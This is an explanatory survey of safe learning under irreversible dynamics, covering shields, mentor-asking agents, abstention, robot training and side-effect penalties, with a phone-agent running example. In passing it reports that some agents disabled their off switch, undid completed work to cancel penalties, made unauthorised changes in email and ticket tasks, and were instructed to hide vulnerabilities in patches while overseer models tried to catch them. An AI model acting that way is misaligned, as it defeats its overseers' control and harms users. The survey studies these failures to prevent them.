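In another test, ObligationGuard gave a coding agent its list of warnings when the agent first tried to finish, and the agent could then continue working. Over 186 tasks, the share of solutions that passed both functional and safety tests rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, compared with 8.1% when the agent was only told to recheck its work. The share that passed the functional tests barely changed, and 22 of the 50 solutions that passed them with ObligationGuard still failed the safety tests.

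### Where filters fail

A shield's guarantee depends on its model of the environment. If the phone company reroutes menu option 2 to the express line, a shield built on the old menu will let an unauthenticated agent choose option 2. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the agent wins if an event outside the model occurs, so the proof doesn't cover anything after that event. A broader model covers more surprises, but the shield then usually permits fewer actions. The shield also needs accurate observations, since it can't enforce the refusal rule if the program that labels events misses a polite refusal.

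*FAITH* learns its filter from experience, including earlier unsafe actions, so someone must first collect that experience, most obviously in a simulator. A learned filter can also misjudge situations its training data didn't cover.

Filters do not prevent harms that nobody listed. A ban on dialling after a refusal does not stop the agent from sending the company 50 emails or from asking a representative to call back every hour.

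A filter may also be left with no permitted action. This can't happen with a correctly modelled shield that starts in its winning region, but real systems can leave that region. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors can make the search for the nearest safe action fail, so they recommend a backup controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses a learned fallback policy for the same purpose.

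Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a procedure midway can itself cause harm. If a representative has cancelled a customer's old payment plan but hasn't yet set up the new one, ending the call could leave the customer with no plan at all. A designer therefore has to choose a fallback for each stage, and some stages may need a person who can take over the call.

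## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

A filter can block an irreversible action only if its designer knew that the action was dangerous. When nobody knows, an agent that learns by trial and error may discover the danger by taking the action, which it then can't undo.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell in advance which is which.

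Suppose the phone agent will handle many disputes with one company. Before the first one, it must register permanently as either a business caller or a private caller. One kind of caller reaches staff who grant every refund, and the other reaches a line where nobody can grant any. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent registers as a business caller, and let $T$ be the number of disputes. If business callers get the refunds, the agent loses $(1-p)T$ refunds on average. If private callers get them, it loses $pT$ on average. The two losses add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more.

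Across 1,000 disputes, then, no learner can guarantee an expected regret below 500 refunds. Theorists usually want *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. Here the average stays at half a refund per dispute however long the agent works, because the agent gets all the useful evidence after it chooses.

Some definitions of regret hide this loss. They compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states that the agent itself reached. After a wrong registration, the best possible policy would win nothing on the useless line either, so the agent appears to have no regret:

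| Comparison over 1,000 disputes | Best policy's refunds | Agent's refunds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the states the agent reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each from the original starting point | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that algorithms with sublinear regret of the more forgiving kind across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

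A guarantee of the stricter kind needs some further assumption:

| Assumption | How it helps | Where it fails for the phone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every mistake is recoverable | The agent can try everything and return | A representative can't forget an account number |
| Someone resets the environment | Each episode starts afresh | The company keeps its records between disputes |
| The agent has prior knowledge | It starts with the exact rule or a known safe policy | Nobody has listed every trap |
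| The agent can get help | It learns about an action without trying it | Someone has to be available and know the answer |

Most of the earlier calculations treated each dispute as a separate episode, which assumes that the agent's situation resets between disputes. The three-call budget does reset, but if a company blocks the agent's number, the block can carry over to later disputes.

### Asking before an unfamiliar action

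Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor that, when asked, shows which action it would take in the current state. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, never sees its rewards and never gets a reset. The agent's regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, where both start from the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to. The mentor may be imperfect, but then the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as that mentor.

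An agent that asked at every step would match the mentor without ever becoming independent. To ask less often, it has to apply old answers to new states, and Plaut and colleagues assume that this works when the states are similar. They describe each state by $n$ numbers and call the assumption *local generalisation*:

$$\left\lVert P(s,\pi^m(s)) - P(s,\pi^m(s'))\right\rVert_{TV} \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

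Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, $P(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state after action $a$, and $L$ is a constant. The left side is the largest change in the probability of any event when the agent, in state $s$, copies what the mentor would do in state $s'$. Copying does little harm if the two states are close.

At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. A default learner, which trains on the mentor's answers, proposes an action.
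2. The agent looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action. At random steps it also asks the mentor, so that the default learner keeps improving.

The second step checks the action as well as the situation. If the default learner proposes accepting a final settlement, the agent asks the mentor unless it has a stored case in which the mentor accepted a similar one. If the mentor rejected the similar settlement, the agent still asks.

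The proof has three stages, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one. For example, with $n = 2$ and a million steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem sets ε to 0.01 and has the agent ask on 100,000 randomly chosen steps.

*Learning from occasional answers.* A learner that saw the mentor's answer at every step would make few mistakes if it chose from a class of policies that was simple enough to learn and included the mentor's. This agent sees the answer on one step in ten, chosen at random, so it makes about ten times as many mistakes, or roughly 10.

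The agent can keep each mistake small by acting without the mentor's advice only when the mentor has chosen the same action in a situation within a distance of 0.01 of the current one. Each mistake then adds about 0.01 to the chance of disaster, for a total of 0.1. Covering a two-dimensional space at this spacing takes around $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ further questions to the mentor.

*From avoiding disaster to earning reward.* In a disaster, the agent can lose at most the reward from all million steps, so raising the chance of disaster by 0.1 lowers its expected reward by at most about 100,000.

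With other numbers, the same calculation gives regret and questions that both grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. For $n = 2$ the exponent is 5/6, and a million steps give the 100,000 found above, so the agent asks for help about one time in ten. The exponent is always below 1, so the share of steps with a question eventually falls to zero, but every extra dimension slows the fall:

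| Dimensions | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 10²⁰² |

Language models typically represent a situation with thousands of numbers, so the bound would allow such an agent to ask at nearly every step. Real situations may vary along far fewer dimensions. Plaut and colleagues also expect that examples collected in advance would greatly reduce the number of questions. For the phone agent, recordings of human staff could serve as these examples.

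An agent that will run longer also has to be more careful from the start. With $n = 2$, the threshold falls from 0.01 for a million steps to 0.001 for a billion, because there are more chances for something to go wrong and more reward to lose.

Local generalisation is probably the most doubtful assumption for telephone calls. "We can credit your account" and "we can't credit your account" sound almost the same but call for opposite responses. Plaut and colleagues consider a similar worry about medical scans. They reply that a good description would place such cases far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description. But they acknowledge that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Their algorithm also takes a lot of computation, and they don't consider it ready for practical use.

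The simple policy class matters too. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that without some such restriction, any algorithm that asks for help at a rate falling to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even if the mentor could always avoid catastrophe and local generalisation holds.

### What the helper has to be good at

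Kosoy's earlier result assumes a less skilled but more cautious advisor. The agent can delegate a step to the advisor, who must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and discards those that become too improbable.

The advisor never enters traps, so any action it might take is safe. The agent acts alone only when, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor has some chance of taking the same action. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor and learns from what it does.

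This agent can outperform its advisor. For example, a human colleague who handles disputes haphazardly but never does anything irreversible could keep the phone agent out of traps while it learns which safe actions win refunds. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent's performance approaches its mentor's.

Kosoy measures time with a discount factor γ, which makes the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The bound on regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the bound on the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. For a horizon of a million steps, these powers are about 32,000 and 32. Both bounds also grow slightly faster than $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. Even a hundred hypotheses, which is very few for a telephone conversation, multiply both bounds by at least 1,000. This raises the regret bound to at least 32 million, well above the million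 that the agent could possibly lose.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) also lets the learner request extra information, here rollouts from its current state. This suits a task that someone can simulate, but not a live call. The paper's bound depends on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to time.

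| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Maillard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Infinitely many, with distances between them | Finite | Finite |
| Help | The mentor's action | The advisor acts for the agent | Rollouts from the current state |
| Main condition | Old answers carry over to similar states | The advisor never enters a trap | Irreversible actions are not too bad |
| Regret, ignoring constants | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | Horizon to the power 3/4 | Proportional to $T$ in the worst case |

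Plaut and colleagues write that the other two regret bounds grow linearly with the number of states. Kosoy's theorem, though, is in terms of the number of hypotheses and doesn't explicitly include the number of states.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may be unavailable to help an agent, either because the mentor is asleep or because they are responsible for a thousand agents at once. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that cannot ask for help but can decline to act. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains or commits to running a policy it already has. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. When the agent abstains, it does not learn what committing would have earned.

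The agent knows in advance that committing is worthwhile at one fully familiar input, and that the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. It uses this to draw a trusted region around the familiar input, with a radius of $\ln T$, or about 14 for a million rounds. It always abstains outside this region. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the results there show that committing does harm. The agent can lose at most about $14L$ from a mistake inside the region, which it can tolerate.

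Caution of this kind is necessary. Liaw and Plaut prove that if inputs can be so unfamiliar that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, whatever the input.

Caution can't help when every input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at a distance of 1,000, and $L = 1$. Committing might earn 1 everywhere, or it might earn 1 minus the distance. Both possibilities agree at the familiar input, so the agent's prior knowledge can't separate them:

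| Reward for committing | Regret if the agent ever commits | Regret if it never commits |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Between 0 and 999 | 1,000 |
| 1 minus the distance | At least 999 | 0 |

Until it commits, the agent sees the same rewards of 0 in both cases, so it can't base its choice on which case it is in. If the two cases are equally likely, its expected regret is at least about 500, and in general the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's proof ends by multiplying by either the probability that the agent ever commits or the probability that it never does, whichever is smaller, and that number could be close to zero. Weighting each case by its own probability fixes this step, because the two probabilities add up to one.

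For inputs from any fixed distribution, the algorithm's regret is sublinear. Apart from constants, it is at most

$$q\,T + (\ln T)^{n+1}\cdot T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$$

where $q$ is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted region. This probability shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, because the region grows too. The logarithm is not a minor detail here. With $n = 2$ and a million rounds, the second term is about 83 million, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most one million. The bound doesn't beat permanent abstention until around 10²⁰ rounds. Real performance may be much better, but the theorem gives a designer little reason to expect so.

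The model also leaves out true traps, where the harm from one mistake never stops. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a loss of 10,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but hardly matters in a run of a billion, whereas being registered as the wrong kind of caller would hurt the phone agent for as long as it worked. The model also assumes that abstaining is harmless. The phone agent can hand back a case before it dials, but when it is halfway through replacing a customer's payment plan, doing nothing may cause harm.

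### Robots that ask after getting stuck

Robotics researchers often use "irreversible" in a weaker sense. A robot arm that knocks a peg off a table can't pick it up again, but a person can. Such mistakes take up people's time, much of it spent watching the robot in case it gets stuck.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-part method called PAINT to train an agent to recognise when it is stuck and ask a person for help.

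The first is a penalty. Every step in an irreversible state earns slightly less than the worst ordinary reward, $R_{\min} - \epsilon$, and the agent stays in such states until help arrives. The value of entering one is therefore

$$\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a worst reward of 0, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this value is −10. In a deterministic environment, any action that leads to a reversible state then has a higher value than any action that leads to an irreversible one.

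The agent also needs to find out which states are irreversible, and the person who comes to help labels them. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only needs to find the first irreversible state in the recording. They check the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 labels.

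A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that the current state is reversible. When that probability falls below one half, the agent asks for help.

All four test environments were simulations:

| Task | How the agent gets stuck | Labels with PAINT | Labels if a person checked every step | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falls into a trench | 3,260 | 200,000 | Fixed reset every 500 steps |
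| Moving a mug | Drops it outside the marked area | 1,021 | About 2 million | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Drops it off the table | 2,083 | About 3 million | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | Flips onto its back | 8,748 | 3 million | About 750 |

The fourth column's figures for the mug and the peg follow from Xie and colleagues' estimate of one intervention per 25,000 steps. Requests on these two tasks also became less frequent as training went on. This greatly reduces the attention needed, though providing thousands of labels is still a lot of work.

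In the maze, the classifier marked nearly everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. This happened to help, since it kept the agent on the route. Labeling a stuck state as normal is more troublesome because it delays the call for help. Xie and colleagues warn that this can happen when an agent first meets a new kind of stuck state late in training.

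PAINT asks for help after the damage is done, while Plaut and colleagues' agent asks before it acts. PAINT has to get stuck many times to learn to recognize when it is stuck. While it waits for help, it even takes random actions to collect more examples. That is sensible in a simulated peg task, but a phone agent that learned this way would have to disclose account numbers before it learned not to.

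### Returning to the starting point

If a robot always finishes in a state from which it can start again, nobody needs to reset it. Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2026) formalize this requirement in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* for several identical agents that work in periods of fixed length. A policy is *periodic* if the agents' distribution over states and actions is the same at the end of a period as at the start. Warehouse robots, for example, should finish their deliveries back at the charging stations. An electricity company that switches water heaters on and off should end each day with the same spread of water temperatures it began with.

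The agents don't know how the environment responds, so at first they will miss the target, and each miss becomes the starting point of the next period. The *periodic regret* therefore adds a penalty to the usual comparison of losses:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[F_t(\pi_t,\rho_t) - F_t(\pi,\rho)\right] + \kappa\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\rho_t-\rho\rVert_1$$

Here $F_t$ is the loss in period $t$, $\pi_t$ is the policy in that period, and $\pi$ is the periodic policy it is compared with. The intended starting distribution is $\rho$, the actual one is $\rho_t$, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. Marin Moreno and colleagues prove that this regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem, so halving the average regret per period takes 16 times as many periods.

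The theorem assumes that periodic policies shrink differences caused by the starting point by a fixed factor in each period. If the factor is one half, a difference of 0.4 falls to 0.2 after one period and 0.1 after two. This assumption rules out permanent traps, because an agent that started in a trap would stay there, and its difference from an agent that started outside would never shrink. The framework therefore removes the need for routine resets but doesn't solve the Heaven or Hell problem.

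The proof also requires at least two agents that don't affect each other. In one version, the learner must observe the whole group's starting distribution. In the other, someone must instead reset one randomly chosen agent at the start of every period. Electricity companies might arrange this with a few willing customers.

### Robots that train on their own deployments

The company Physical Intelligence has trained real robots on their own work, with people on hand to correct them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, describe the method, which they call RECAP. It starts from a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. For each task, they first fine-tune the model on human demonstrations and then repeat these steps:

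1. Run the robot on the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
2. Train a second model to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt carries a large extra penalty.
3. Use these predictions to label the robot's actions as better or worse than a chosen threshold. Label every human correction as better.
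4. Retrain the robot's policy on all the data, with the label as part of its input. In use, the input always asks for a "better" action.

The labels let the policy learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. Amin and colleagues admit that counting every correction as good is a simplification, since operators don't always choose the best movement and taking over can disrupt an attempt.

In tests on a two-armed robot, adding the robot's own experience to the training data more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with training the same model only on demonstrations. The robot succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. In longer trials, it made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for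 use in a factory.

Three experiments show how much practice the improvements took. Each had two rounds:

| Task | Attempts per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 300 without corrections | Success above 90% after one round; 50% more successes per hour after two |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with an operator ready to intervene | Successes per hour fell in the first round and doubled in the second; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
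| Folding T-shirts with the collar centred and facing up | 600 without corrections | 97% success from a starting position that often defeated the earlier policy |

Amin and colleagues tested two other training methods on the same robot data for a task with T-shirts and shorts, and both performed much worse than RECAP. The robot also performed worse when they removed the uncorrected attempts from its training data, so demonstrations and corrections alone did not account for the gains.

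Amin and colleagues list the method's reliance on people for labels, interventions and resets as its first limitation. The three experiments in the table add up to 3,720 attempts. A person had to judge the result of each one, and people also had to reset the scene between attempts. Operators monitored 720 of the box attempts, which would come to 120 hours if each ran to the ten-minute time limit. Each round of retraining used an average of about 200 hours of computing on an advanced graphics processor.

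RECAP's reward covers only success and speed, with no separate penalty for damage along the way. Damage to a box counts against success, but a robot that spills coffee and still serves a good cup would lose points only for the wasted time. This matters little when a ruined attempt wastes a sheet of cardboard. An operator can also see a robot arm going wrong and take over before it finishes the movement. Someone listening in on the phone agent has no such warning, because by the time they hear it read out an account number, the number has already been disclosed. To prevent that kind of mistake, the agent has to ask before it speaks.

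## Penalising lasting changes nobody listed

Penalties for named actions, limits on violations and filters all need somebody to foresee the harm. Suppose a representative offers the phone agent the 40 dollars if the customer moves to a new tariff, and customers who leave the old tariff can't rejoin it. None of the agent's four rules mentions tariffs, so accepting counts as a success that breaks no rules, even if the old tariff was worth far more than 40 dollars.

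A *side-effect penalty* discourages lasting change in general, so the designer doesn't have to list each harm. The argument for it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is that people already like much of the world as it is, so a change made at random will probably make things worse. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a *baseline* state that would have come about by default, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is a weight.

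### Reachable states and attainable goals

One simple choice of $d$ is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that an agent would then pay the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their own measure, *relative reachability*, looks at every state the agent might want to get to. Let $R(x;y)$ be $\gamma^N$ averaged over runs of the policy that gets from $x$ to $y$ fastest, where $N$ is the number of steps. It is 0 if the agent can't get there at all. Then

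$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\left(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\;0\right)$$

The agent pays for states that have become harder to reach and gets nothing for states that have become easier.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could collect under the $i$-th of these after action $a$, and ∅ means doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

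$$R(s,a)-\beta\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

This method penalises gains in ability as much as losses. If an agent's operators are about to switch it off, disabling the switch makes almost every goal easier, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this using a baseline world in which the agent never acted. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. However, penalising gains also gives an agent less reason to make improvements.

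### A box in a corner

In this grid the agent (A) must reach the goal (G), and a box (B) is in the way. The agent can push the box but not pull it.

```
# # # # # #
# . A # # #
# . B . . #
# # . . . #
# # # . G #
# # # # # #
```

The agent can reach the goal in five moves by pushing the box down, but this leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. Or it can walk round to the left and push the box right, which takes seven moves. As in Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move.

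The agent and the box can be placed on the eleven open squares in 110 ways, and 60 of these arrangements are reachable from the start. Pushing the box down leaves 10 reachable, and pushing it right leaves 47. For AUP, we use five auxiliary goals. Four are to have the box in each of the four squares where it can get stuck, and the fifth is to have the agent in the top-left square. Each goal is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it. Pushing the box down makes three of the five goals impossible, and pushing it right makes one impossible.

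The table compares each push with waiting for one step. The comparison is undiscounted, and the world continues after the agent reaches the goal. No other move on either route incurs a penalty.

| | Push down | Push right |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 45 | 43 |
| Penalty if the agent can't restore the earlier state | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 50/110 = 0.45 | 13/110 = 0.12 |
| AUP | 3/5 = 0.6 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
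| Total with relative reachability, β = 10 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| Total with AUP, β = 10 | 39 | 41 |

An agent that cares only about the outcome pushes the box down. An agent with the simple penalty does too, because neither that push nor the one on the longer route is strictly reversible. On the longer route, the agent can push the box back from the right, but it ends up on the other side of the box. With relative reachability, the agent favours the longer route once β is above about 6, and with AUP it does so once β is above 5.

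### Choosing the baseline

Using the starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, penalises the agent for changes that other people make. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant environment, a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer, and agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Similarly, a phone agent with this baseline would have a reason to obstruct the customer's partner from moving the household to another company.

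Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted avoids that problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it counted as a change and was penalised. Some agents collected the reward and then cancelled the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. The phone agent would be offsetting if it won the refund and then asked the company to reverse it.

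Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with skipping only the current step. The agent is penalised for a change only once, when it makes the change, so it can't reduce later penalties by undoing it. But an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt gets no penalty at that step, and by the time the vase falls, skipping a step wouldn't save it, so the agent isn't penalised then either. The usual fix is to simulate what would happen if the agent took the current action and then stopped acting, and compare that with what would happen if it stopped without taking the action.

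Even that misses some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to a shop. Wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. From then on the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore returns to the baseline in which the agent never acted.

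So undoing an effect is sometimes right (the door) and sometimes wrong (the vase on the belt). Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline distinguishes these cases. One proposal is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but they point out that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest protecting the effects that follow causally from the goal and allowing the agent to undo the rest. This requires a causal model of the task and a clear goal state, and they leave open what to do for tasks without them.

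Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so an agent at the wheel would not be penalised for any damage that the crash would have caused anyway.

### From small grids to SafeLife

These early experiments show that the penalties can work, though under favourable conditions. Relative reachability and attainable utility both did well with the stepwise baseline on Krakovna and colleagues' three main grids. But the researchers chose β separately for each grid by checking which of eight values scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, and no one has such a measure for unforeseen harms.

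Turner and colleagues' full method, which used a perfect model of each grid, passed all five of their tests, but a version without a model failed the off-switch test. As few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects in a box-pushing world. In most of the grids, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. As a result, an agent with β above 1 never finished the task.

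*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die by fixed rules. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain cells, and the green patterns stand for things it should leave alone. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to it with a single auxiliary reward, which came from a network that compresses the agent's view into one number. These results are relative to the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

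| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Build cells, with random growth nearby | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

The 28% may overstate how well AUP works, since the same settings left just over half of the side effects in another set of runs on that task. When Turner and colleagues raised the weight far enough, the agent stopped moving. They also note that AUP affects the agent's final policy but doesn't prevent damaging mistakes during training. This is a serious limitation for an agent that learns on live calls.

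### Tests on language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. While the agent is in use, the penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise, much like a multiplier, so the long-run violation rate approaches a chosen target. This requires no training.

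They tried it on a text adventure game, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers:

| Target rate | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Violations fell by about 40% at the loosest target, with no visible loss of reward. But each overseer checked for a named kind of wrong, such as dishonesty or unfairness, so this hardly tested harms nobody had listed.

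Their coding test comes closer, because the overseers had to flag anything suspicious without knowing what to look for. The agent wrote three patches for each bug, and half the time it was told to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Always choosing the thorough patch fixed 29.0% of bugs and let vulnerabilities through 55.0% of the time. Always choosing the most minimal patch fixed 12.0% and let none through. With a target of 5%, the method fixed 14.3% and let through 5.0%. But choosing the thorough patch at random 9% of the time, and the minimal one otherwise, would also let through 5% and would fix about 13.5%, so the overseers added less than one percentage point to the share of bugs fixed. Overman and Bayati say that the method suits long-run rates better than rare catastrophes, and it needs a baseline action known to be safe.

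Another approach lists what the agent may change and counts every other change as a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Across 11 models, all older than today's leading ones, agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer. Among successful runs the share was 12.8%, but that includes ambiguous requests, where the test required the agent to ask first. On clear requests it was 4.1%. The benchmark counts unauthorised changes whether or not they are reversible.

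*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels a tool "write" if its effects can be corrected later and "destructive" if they can't. Sending an email is destructive because recipients may read it before it can be corrected. The agent has to propose a destructive action and wait for confirmation. Small models learned to do this for the tools they trained on, but did it much less often with unfamiliar tools, apparently because they had tied the behaviour to the tools' names. A phone agent would need such labels for sentences, but a sentence like "yes, go ahead" can be harmless or irreversible depending on what came before it.

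### Learning which actions can be undone

If nobody supplies labels, an agent can try to learn them from the order of events. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to tell which of two observations from the same run came first. The network learns to place a whole vase before a broken one, but it can't reliably order an open door and a closed one. If an action leads from $s$ to $s'$, its estimated reversibility is the probability that $s$ comes after $s'$ in a run that contains both.

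They prove that this estimate is at least half the true chance of returning to $s$ under the agent's current policy, so a very low estimate means that the agent hardly ever gets back, not that it can't. If the policy takes every action with probability at least ρ, and an action can be undone in $K$ steps, the estimate is only guaranteed to be at least $\rho^K/2$. One push in their box puzzles takes 17 moves to undo. With ρ = 0.05, the guaranteed minimum is about $4\times10^{-23}$, which no network could distinguish from zero.

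The estimate can serve as a penalty or as a filter that rejects actions below a threshold. An agent trained with the penalty learned to solve all 1,000 box puzzles in a set. An agent trained with the filter crossed a garden and never stepped on the grass, even during training, although it learned more slowly. However, the filter was trained on examples from an earlier agent that moved at random and must have stepped on some grass to provide them.

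Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, count how often the agent returns to a state within a fixed number of steps. Their method also restores the agent's previous state after a bad move. It cut falls in a simple cliff-walking task by over 99.8%, and their ablations show that restoring the state was the critical part. Only a simulator or a system with backups can do that, so an agent couldn't use this method to undo a phone call.

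### What the objections leave standing

All of these measures depend on how the designer describes a state. If the description leaves out tariffs, changing the tariff incurs no penalty. Too much detail is just as bad. Putting the whole call log into the state solved the earlier problem of rules about history, but it makes relative reachability useless here. Two different logs never become the same again, so a greeting and a tariff change both rule out exactly the states that would have followed silence, and both receive the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback. That helps, but it requires someone to say what matters, which the penalty was supposed to avoid. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that pays for its waste by mass and so would release a little poison rather than a lot of oxygen. They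 regard how to specify such values as an open question.

Some tasks also require irreversible change, such as breaking eggs for an omelette or closing an account at a customer's request. A penalty, unlike a ban, permits such a change when the reward is large enough. But the penalty weight β must then be low enough that the agent still does the task. If closing the account has a deviation of 0.5 and success gives a reward of 1, β has to stay below 2. The penalty for a needless loss with a deviation of 0.05 is then less than 0.1, so the agent will accept that loss to raise its chance of success by ten percentage points.

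Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This would be easy in the box grid, where relative reachability produces the safe route for any β from about 6 to 360 if standing still scores 0. Lindner and colleagues warn that in other tasks the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. They also propose treating a high penalty as a reason to ask the designer, which would suit the tariff offer well and doesn't require an exact weight.

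The objection with the weakest reply is that the penalty can fail when many agents act at once. Suppose a company closes its telephone disputes line if it gets more than 10,000 calls in a month, and 20,000 agents make one call each. The line would still close if any one agent had not called, so no agent is penalised for closing it. If the baseline were instead a world where none of the agents called, they would all be penalised, but each would get the same penalty whether or not it called, so none would have a reason to hold back. An operator could cap the total number of calls, but only after somebody had foreseen the problem. None of the experiments above put several learning agents in one world, although *SafeLife 1.0* proposed doing so in 2019.
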